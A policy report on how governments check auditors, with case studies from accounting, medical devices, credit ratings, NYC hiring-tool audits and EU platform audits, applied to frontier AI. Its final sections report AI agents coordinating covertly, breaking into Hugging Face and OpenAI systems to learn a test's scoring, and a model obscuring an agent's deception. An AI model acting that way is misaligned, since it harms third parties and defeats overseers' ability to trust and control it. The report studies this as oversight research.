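KPMG found another way to defeat inspections, by learning in advance which of its audits would be checked. In 2015, it hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection. The employee's former colleagues later leaked more lists, and senior KPMG staff used them to review and revise the papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived. Both organisations dismissed people over the leak, according to headlines in Compliance Week's *All PCAOB articles*. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating in staff training exams.

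A leak like this is worse than a cut in the number of inspections. If inspectors look at one audit in five and the firm doesn't know which, each audit has a 20% chance of inspection, so the firm has some reason to do all of them well. If the firm does know, it can neglect the four that won't be inspected and tidy up the fifth at the last minute. The overseer then also sees the firm's work as better than it is.

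KPMG got the lists through ordinary hiring. AI auditing is such a small field that the people who inspect auditors would often have worked for them or hope to work for them. A government could make leaks less useful by choosing which audits to inspect at the last moment, or by freezing the auditor's files before it announces its choice.

### Better auditors or weaker inspectors?

The deficiency rates reported by the PCAOB have recently fallen sharply. The table gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The figures for individual firms come from Ho and Flook. Those for all firms come from Jha and, for 2023, the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

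| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

These numbers could reflect either better audits or weaker inspections. An improvement in audits on this scale would be very good news, because the Big Four audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value.

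George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects this is part of the explanation. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the Big Four's improvement in 2025 was luck. If the trend since 2022 had continued, their rate would have been about 17% rather than 8%. The reports also came out in August 2026, while the previous year's came out in March, and the four firms' reports are dated up to nine weeks apart.

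Kramer thinks the most plausible reason for the scattered dates is that firms persuaded the PCAOB's leaders, or the SEC, to remove findings that staff had proposed. A firm has 30 days to object to its draft inspection report and can then ask the SEC to review the final version, and the whole process is confidential. Kramer admits that this explanation is speculation based on further speculation, but finds it even more speculative to credit the results entirely to four firms making huge improvements at the same time.

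The firms have a reasonable case. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Deloitte had a rate of 4% in 2020, so 5% is not unprecedented. Kramer's trend also starts from a bad year. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports that the Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021 before it rose to 26%. The acting chair, George Botic, reported lower preliminary rates for the largest firms in September 2025, months before the present chair took office.

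The deficiency rate also fell at small US firms outside the big international networks, from 53% to 32% according to Jha, so the fall was not confined to firms with political influence. That weakens the idea that a few powerful firms got special treatment, though it fits equally well with a regulator that had become gentler with everyone. Outside the United States, the same inspectors found slightly more deficiencies in the big networks' audits (26%, up from 24%). Audit regulators around the world also reported a small increase in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

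The published figures can't settle the matter. Kramer's odds rule out luck if inspectors chose and judged audits the same way in both years, which is in doubt. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, has said that the board is still working out what produced the results. A second set of inspectors could settle it by reviewing some of the same audits without knowing the first verdict. A government that oversees AI auditors should probably plan for such second reviews from the start, since a low rate of discovered misses is just as ambiguous in AI auditing.

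### How secure is the PCAOB?

Kramer's suspicions rest partly on what has happened to the PCAOB since 2025. The House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. One large law firm has told accounting firms that there has "never been a better time" to challenge the PCAOB's findings.

The PCAOB's budget has also fallen, though not dramatically. For 2026 it was cut by 9.4% to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay was cut by 52% to about $323,000. The PCAOB planned to go from 864 staff to 817 over the year, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. It has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, according to Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. In the same plan,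 the PCAOB promises to overhaul its inspections so that they spot bad audits faster.

Other changes point towards lighter oversight. The PCAOB has proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. It also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

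The PCAOB has 800 staff and more than $300 million a year, which is ample capacity by any standard AI regulators could hope for. If it has become less effective, changes in its leadership are a more likely cause than a budget cut of under 10%. A new board could lower the discovery rate even if the number of inspectors stayed the same.

Inspection does not guarantee good audits either. In 2025, PCAOB staff found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The PCAOB still lacks a permanent inspection programme for these auditors, which may partly explain the faults.

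### Medical devices and the PIP scandal

In the European Union (EU), the maker of a riskier medical device hires a "notified body", usually a private company, to examine the device's design and the maker's quality system. If the notified body is satisfied, the maker can sell the device throughout the EU. National authorities approve and supervise the notified bodies in their own countries, but no central EU agency approves devices before they go on sale.

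This arrangement gives both notified bodies and the national authorities that oversee them a reason to be lenient. Manufacturers can choose a notified body anywhere in the EU, so a strict one risks losing clients. A strict national authority mainly hurts the notified bodies in its own country, while patients across the EU share the benefit.

The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For years, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap gel made from industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system since the late 1990s and did not notice the substitution. French government inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, after an unusual number of implants had ruptured.

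TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors came and showed them false records. TÜV Rheinland was a victim of this fraud, as it has always said, but it never tested an implant or compared PIP's purchases of the approved gel with the number of implants PIP made. Either check could have exposed the fraud.

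The plants audited in Gujarat also knew when the auditor was coming. But TÜV Rheinland, unlike the Gujarat auditors, may have done everything that its contract and the law clearly required. Having more money at risk would have made it more diligent only if its duties had included looking for deception.

The courts took years to decide what TÜV Rheinland should have done. A German woman with PIP implants sued it, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The German courts then rejected the woman's claim. In 2020, however, Germany's highest civil court accepted in another case that patients could in principle hold a notified body liable. French courts issued conflicting rulings, and in 2021 the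 Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The Court of Justice's rule gives auditors an incentive to check little, because an auditor that checks little will rarely find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate further. An AI law that required auditors only to follow up on warning signs would create the same incentive.

Lawsuits can raise the discovery rate without any effort by a regulator, but they are slow. The Paris ruling came 13 years after the last of the eight visits, and a loss that far in the future gives an auditor little reason to be careful.

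### What governments found when they checked notified bodies

PIP was a fraud, so it is weak evidence of how notified bodies treated ordinary applications. In 2012, reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested this by posing as the makers of a new artificial hip and giving notified bodies a file based on a design that had already harmed patients. At least one was ready to approve it. Rahman suggests planting flaws like this to check monitors, and this test needed only a few reporters rather than a government agency. The reporters did not approach a random sample, so the test could show only that lenient notified bodies existed.

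From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other countries' authorities joined each national authority in assessing its notified bodies. These experts had less reason than the home authority to protect a local firm. The joint assessments found that some notified bodies had staff without the right qualifications or did not properly examine the clinical evidence for a device. Some notified bodies lost their status, gave it up or had to stop certifying certain kinds of device. The number of notified bodies fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 by 2017.

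The Commission also told notified bodies in 2013 to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years and to test samples of their devices. An EU regulation adopted in 2017 made joint assessments a condition of approval and required surprise visits at least once every five years.

The national authorities had approved all of these notified bodies and were already supposed to be supervising them, so the joint assessments suggest that national supervision had been weak in several countries. The assessments do not show how much safer devices became, because all notified bodies faced the new checks and there was no group to compare them with. Some of the bodies that left may also have done so because the work was no longer worth the cost.

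Tighter checks also created a shortage of notified bodies. Every notified body had to qualify again under the 2017 regulation, and only about 20 had done so when the regulation took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers could not get certificates in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to 2027 or 2028. The EU had started with dozens of notified bodies. A government with only a few competent auditors of frontier AI would be much less able to remove any without causing a shortage.

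### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for ratings by subscribing to rating agencies' publications. In the early 1970s, the agencies began charging borrowers instead, partly because photocopiers let investors easily share publications without paying.

Before 2008, the three main credit rating agencies (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch) gave their top rating, triple-A, to large numbers of securities built from home loans. Moody's gave it to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

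From 1975, the SEC recognised certain credit rating agencies, and many financial rules relied on their ratings, but it hardly checked their work afterwards. A 2006 law gave the SEC the power to inspect the agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. It could check whether an agency followed its own procedures but could not require better ones. The first agencies registered under the law in September 2007, when the mortgage market was already collapsing. SEC staff then found agencies that had struggled with the volume of new deals, left important parts of their methods undocumented and managed conflicts of interest poorly.

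Investors discovered that the ratings were wrong only when large numbers of homeowners stopped paying their mortgages. The agencies had rated thousands of similar securities using similar assumptions about house prices, so the errors came to light together, too late for anyone to correct them. This is a reason not to rely on accidents to expose bad AI audits.

### Was the problem who paid or who checked?

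In Gujarat, the researchers simultaneously changed who paid the auditors and who checked them. The history of accounting and credit ratings lets us examine payment and checking separately.

Checking auditors helps even when they depend on their clients for money. Lamoreaux's study isolates the effect of checking fairly well, because companies hired and paid their own auditors whether or not the PCAOB could inspect those auditors. The payment arrangement therefore cannot explain why the auditors open to inspection did better. DeFond and Lennox's findings support the same conclusion, because auditors gave unfavorable opinions more often even though clients could dismiss them for it.

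Credit ratings provide the best test of how an auditor's judgement changes when the company being audited pays for the audit. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged the companies, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Nobody was checking either agency closely in those years, so payment alone caused the change. Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, but an agency's judgement should not depend on who is paying.

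But payment alone does not explain the disaster of 2008. Companies had been paying for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds for more than 30 years, and those ratings held up far better than the ratings of mortgage securities. Mortgage securities were newer and more complicated. A handful of banks also arranged most of them, and a bank that disliked a rating could take its next deal to a rival agency, whereas an ordinary company issues bonds only occasionally. Frontier AI resembles the mortgage market in having new technology and a few large clients.

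Stricter rules on rating agencies also had mixed results. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the agencies easier to sue and gave the SEC more power over them, but borrowers still paid for their own ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that agencies then gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by rating bonds more pessimistically, as one would expect if they were penalized for failing to warn of a default but not for false warnings.

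These studies do not show whether it matters more who pays auditors or whether anyone checks their work, because they measure different things in different industries. The two effects can't be separated in the PIP case, because the manufacturer chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, the national authority supervised TÜV lightly, and the law did not clearly require TÜV to look for fraud. Even if a public fund had paid for the same eight announced visits, PIP could still have hidden the silicone before each one.

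## What have the audit laws already in force for algorithms shown?

New York City and the European Union already require companies to have certain algorithms independently audited every year. Neither law targets frontier developers, but both show how companies, auditors and regulators behave once audits become mandatory. New York City relies mostly on complaints to find violations. The EU has a much stronger regulator, the European Commission, but large accounting firms carry out most of the audits.

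### New York City's rules for hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or statistics to score, classify or recommend people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

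A bias audit mostly consists of calculating the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then dividing each share by the highest share. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

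Employers must publish a summary of the audit results and tell applicants about the tool ten business days before using it. But the law sets no pass mark, according to the city agency that enforces it (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023)). An employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

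The city does not approve auditors either. They must be independent of the employer and of the company that made the tool, but they need no licence. The law imposes duties only on employers, who face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. An auditor who does a poor job therefore has no payment or licence to lose, even if the city finds out.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Under the agency's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a manager's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. The city keeps no central register of audits, so officials can't look up who has filed one.

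The agency learns of violations mainly from complaints, which people can make online or through 311, the city's phone line for public services. The agency asks complainants for the tool's name and type. But an applicant whose employer illegally gave no notice would rarely know that a tool was used, let alone its name.

### How many employers posted audits?

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

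These figures are surprisingly low, but they do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might use no hiring software, or might have decided that the law did not cover its software. It might also have an audit that it chose not to publish or that the students could not find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers who comply but not those who don't.

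The audits that employers did publish looked good, with about 96% of impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair, but employers may also have withheld bad results. The fines for a single violation lasting a year would total at most $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case. Consumer Reports' *New Research* relays the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may advise companies that breaking the audit law is safer than complying.

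A later search had similar results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

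The published audits were also weak evidence of fairness, partly because many applicants had not stated their sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is a healthy 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If they were 20 men the tool selected and 20 women it rejected, the true ratio would be about 0.64. That is an extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

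Even a diligent auditor may struggle to find out more, because most employers lease their hiring software. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the software's inner workings or training data.

### How well did the city check?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the agency had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures, made test calls to 311 and re-examined companies that the agency had already reviewed.

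The Comptroller's staff in effect rechecked the regulator's work. The agency had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

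If there were exactly 17 real violations, including the one the agency found, the agency's discovery rate was about 6%. At that rate, a revocable payment would have to exceed 17 times the extra profit an auditor makes by being careless rather than thorough. These figures are rough because nobody has confirmed all the violations, some were probably the employer's fault rather than the auditor's, and the Comptroller's staff may have missed others.

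A shortage of expertise does not fully explain the result. The agency had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews and an arrangement for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but its reviewers used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

The complaint system also worked badly. About 75% of the Comptroller's test calls never reached the agency, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Staff did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. The agency received very few real complaints and had not investigated why.

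In its reply, the agency said that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a complaint system that applicants can barely use would produce few complaints however many employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

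### What has the city changed since?

The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technologists. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations that did not depend on complaints, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

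These refusals matter more than the promises because better call handling will help people who already suspect a violation, but most applicants have no way of suspecting one.

The agency as a whole has changed more. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the agency more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the agency also has a new research and analytics division and lists algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws.

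It is unclear how much of this has extended to Local Law 144. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their hiring tools, which suggests it expects closer attention. But in August 2026, the agency's web page on the law still listed no public events about it after May 2023. That same month, Cunningham and Witt (2026) wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that enforcement could tighten if the agency followed the recommendations.

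In the City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the city council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. Connecticut has drawn on New York's law for its own rules on hiring software, which take effect in October 2027. They require employers to notify people about the software but do not require bias audits.

### Audits of large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of them must hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor must have expertise in risk management and algorithms, and the audited company must provide all relevant data.

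Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are much broader than New York's. In the first round, auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Some are simple, such as confirming receipt when a user reports illegal content. Articles 34 and 35 are much harder to audit, because they require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to public health, elections and fundamental rights.

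Auditors' conclusions can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the conclusion is not positive, they must recommend specific changes. The platform publishes the report and an account of what it has done in response.

Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) did 17 of the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Before the audit reports came out, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warned that traditional auditors could crowd out more ambitious ways of testing algorithms.

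### How did the auditors differ?

In the first audit reports, published in late 2024, 18 of the 19 platforms received adverse or qualified overall opinions, by KPMG's count. The auditors were much gentler on systemic risk, where only X received any negative conclusions. Both results can be true because a platform could fail a few of its 178 obligations and still do well on the most important ones.

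The table shows how auditors treated the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

| Platform and round | Auditor | Conclusion on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, first round | EY | None, because of a Commission investigation |
| TikTok and AliExpress, first round | KPMG | None, because of a Commission investigation |
| X, first round | FTI Consulting | Partly negative, despite a Commission investigation |
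| The other 14 services, first round | Mostly Big Four firms | Positive, or positive with comments |
| X, second round | BDO | None where the Commission was investigating |

The auditors who gave no conclusion argued that the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. An industry group to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong had recommended this approach. In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in Article 37 that permits such gaps, and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that auditors mainly feared being contradicted by the Commission and then held liable.

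FTI Consulting, X's auditor, still concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but could not produce it for the auditor.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, partly because the Commission might later disagree with them. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 platforms audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X may have had other reasons for the change, but other auditors could easily conclude that they will lose clients if they criticize them.

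FTI's harsher report does not prove that FTI was a better auditor, since X may have been less compliant than other platforms. BDO's report can't settle this because BDO gave no opinion on the disputed points.

Holznagel also criticizes the quality of EY's work. Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY would give no legal interpretations, so it often used Facebook's own definitions of what the law required. For example, the law requires platforms to handle certain complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY said that one of Facebook's definitions was inadequate.

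This approach can miss problems. Platforms must offer users recommendations that are not based on profiling, and campaigners complained that Facebook's version of this option did not stay switched on. EY did not report this as a problem. Thorough testing of the app could have revealed it, but the auditors' reports describe little such testing. One of EY's checks was to submit or inspect a notice in Facebook's reporting system and confirm that a receipt arrived.

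<br>

EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give an opinion on how platforms' algorithms were designed, operated and monitored. This is a serious omission, because recommendation algorithms are one of the main sources of the risks the DSA is meant to reduce.

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the same 19 audits and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices. These practices are easier to audit than systemic risk, so the difficulty of the subject only partly explains the audits' problems.

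The second round of audit reports, published in late 2025, covered 23 services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). BDO's work for X suggests that the practice of withholding conclusions was spreading.

### Has the Commission acted on the audits?

Little public evidence suggests that the Commission has acted on an audit or taken action against an auditor. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, but it had been investigating X since 2023, and it bases its fines on its own legal findings. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) report that the Commission also obtained binding commitments from TikTok in 2025. The audits may have helped its investigators in either case without the public knowing.

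When Albert wrote that month, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold conclusions during an investigation. An unnamed Commission official told the news service MLex that the first round of audits was largely a success and that auditors had done it "diligently". The official did not rule out regulatory action and said the Commission was watching for problems in the audit market.

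That praise is hard to reconcile with Holznagel's findings, though the official may have been judging the audits as a first attempt. Auditors had no precedents, and the law gives them few benchmarks for systemic risk. Political pressure may also explain the Commission's caution, since Albert expects the US government and some American technology companies to fight any enforcement on systemic risk.

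### How much of this is a lack of capacity?

The small number of published audits in New York is poor evidence that government oversight capacity is weak. The law defines covered tools narrowly, which could explain much of the low number. Even a fully staffed agency would find few audits if few employers needed them.

The Comptroller's re-examination is better evidence because all 32 companies had published audits, which made a dispute over whether the law covered their tools less likely. The law's definition can therefore hardly explain why the agency found one problem and the Comptroller found 17. The most likely explanation is that the agency did not look carefully enough. Using the workbook would have helped, and more money might have helped too.

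Legal definitions also affect how much capacity a regulator needs. To show that an employer should have had an audit, New York's officials may have to find out how much weight its managers gave to a score, which could take interviews and internal records. If the law covered every tool that scored applicants and required employers to register each one, a clerk could find many of the missing audits by comparing the list of registered tools with a list of audits.

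The Commission has far more power than New York's agency because it can investigate platforms itself and impose large fines. But investigating a platform does not automatically improve the work of the platform's auditor. For that, the Commission would also have to compare its findings with the auditor's and impose some consequence if the auditor had missed something.

A Commission investigation could serve as a back-check on auditors, since it examines the same conduct with stronger powers. But when auditors withhold their conclusions on anything under investigation, the Commission has no audit opinion to compare with its own findings and can never show that the auditors were wrong. Their record then looks clean only because they avoid the questions on which they could be checked.

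The same tactic could undermine a revocable payment for AI auditors. An auditor that gives no opinion on a dangerous model has technically not passed an unsafe developer, so it could keep its money. To prevent this, the state would have to withhold payment for unanswered questions unless the auditor had a good reason, such as a developer's refusal to provide access. The state would then need staff who could judge whether the auditor's reasons were valid.

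More capacity would not fully solve the problem of vague standards. If the law does not define a reasonable assessment of systemic risk, the Commission can't easily prove that an auditor was wrong to approve a particular assessment.

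## What would a government need in order to check the auditors of frontier developers?

To discover that an auditor passed an unsafe developer, a government has to reopen the right audit, find what the auditor overlooked, and act on it. The discovery rate is roughly the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose a government reopens one audit in five, finds the problem in 60% of the faulty audits it reopens, and acts on 90% of the problems it finds. Its discovery rate is about 11%, so a revocable payment would have to exceed about nine times the profit gap between careless and thorough auditing. If the government reopened every audit, the rate would be 54% and the minimum payment would be just under twice the gap.

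The 60% figure is probably optimistic, because a government team with the same tools and few weeks as the auditor would often miss the same dangers.

### What each task takes

The state also has to decide which firms may audit and remove those that do badly, so it has five tasks in all. The table's staffing ranges for reading reports and repeating tests come from estimates in *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). These estimates are for auditing one model in the near future, assuming the risks turn out to be high. The other entries are rough judgements.

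| Task | Staff | Access | Computing | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging who is competent | A few specialists for each kind of risk | Open models with planted flaws | Small | To license auditors and see who funds them |
| Reading reports critically | 3–20 people for a month | The auditor's files and full report | Small | To demand files and question the auditor's staff |
| Repeating tests | 10–100 people for a month, for each main kind of test | The same version of the model, sometimes with its internals | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars | To enter at short notice and have models and records preserved |
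| Learning of incidents | A standing team of investigators | Logs, training records and sometimes the model | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars per incident | To compel evidence and protect whistleblowers |
| Withdrawing approval | Lawyers and a few specialists | The evidence from the other tasks | None | To suspend, fine and replace auditors |

Judging auditors' competence is the easiest task to start with, because a government can do it without any developer's cooperation. It could plant flaws in a model that anyone can download and test whether applicants find them, but its staff would need the skill to plant flaws that applicants do not expect.

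Reading test reports critically takes far less labour than running the tests. Stein and colleagues expect each of four kinds of testing to need 10 to 100 people for a month: probing by weapons experts, attempts to draw out hidden capabilities, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. Judging all the resulting evidence takes 3 to 20 people for a month, less than a tenth of the total labour, so a state with a small staff can read every report.

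Repeating an auditor's test is of little use unless the government tests the same model. Developers update and retire models, so the government needs the power to make them keep old versions. Stein and colleagues recommend security clearances for people who run the most intrusive tests, which involve a model's weights. A government could also order a second audit instead of repeating the tests itself. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft US House bill (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would let a federal agency make a large developer obtain an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The agency would need fewer staff, but the provision doesn't specify who would choose the second auditor.

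A government needs sources other than the developer to learn of incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without OpenAI's knowledge, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A legal duty to report incidents would not have helped until OpenAI found out. Victims and employees may know sooner, so the government needs to give them a way to report incidents, and it needs staff who can tell serious reports from trivial ones.

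A government can have the legal power to demand evidence without an AI-specific law. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena over the attack in August. But the government would still need people who can understand the documents a subpoena produces.

To withdraw an auditor's approval, a government needs lawyers more than engineers, and the lawyers need evidence that will survive an appeal. The government also needs someone to take over the auditor's clients. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts under contract for surges in demand. These experts could also stand in for a suspended auditor.

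### What one investigation cost

The attack on Hugging Face led to the clearest public example of what a close outside investigation requires. OpenAI had been running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to message one another. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

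OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not run the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to request any further data.

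METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI to run OpenAI's own model GPT-5.6 Sol. It needed the model because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read. OpenAI also had to raise METR's usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million word fragments a minute. Without a large computing budget, even excellent government investigators might have been unable to get through the evidence.

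GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that took part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's attempt to insert malicious code into a Hugging Face project was deceptive. METR did not notice the model lying, but could not rule this out. A government with its own budget could run a different model on its own machines, which would also keep the developer from controlling the speed of the work.

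OpenAI decided much of what METR's investigation covered. It set the dates, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions in advance. The investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Axios reports that OpenAI's internal investigation found the company's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. This is one of the most important findings about the incident, and METR could not check it.

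OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. It also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that the risk of discouraging them from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about this pressure counts in its favour, but a state should not need to worry about whether a developer will invite it back.

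More access improved METR's work. METR planned to stay for two days, and at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which METR already had. METR significantly expanded and revised its report as a result. For example, it had thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the extra data, but it could have refused.

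METR has called for broader access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How many people would it take?

Stein and colleagues estimated the size of a public body for AI audits from nine existing audit systems, mostly in the United States. For seven of them, they divided the number of government staff who work on audits by the industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by the 2024 revenue of the US generative AI industry, about $25 billion. Aviation, for example, has about 1,800 such staff for an industry of $63 billion, or 29 per billion dollars. The same ratio would give AI about 720.

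| Industry | Government audit staff | Scaled to AI in 2024 | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | On demand |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | On demand |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 | If there is suspicion |
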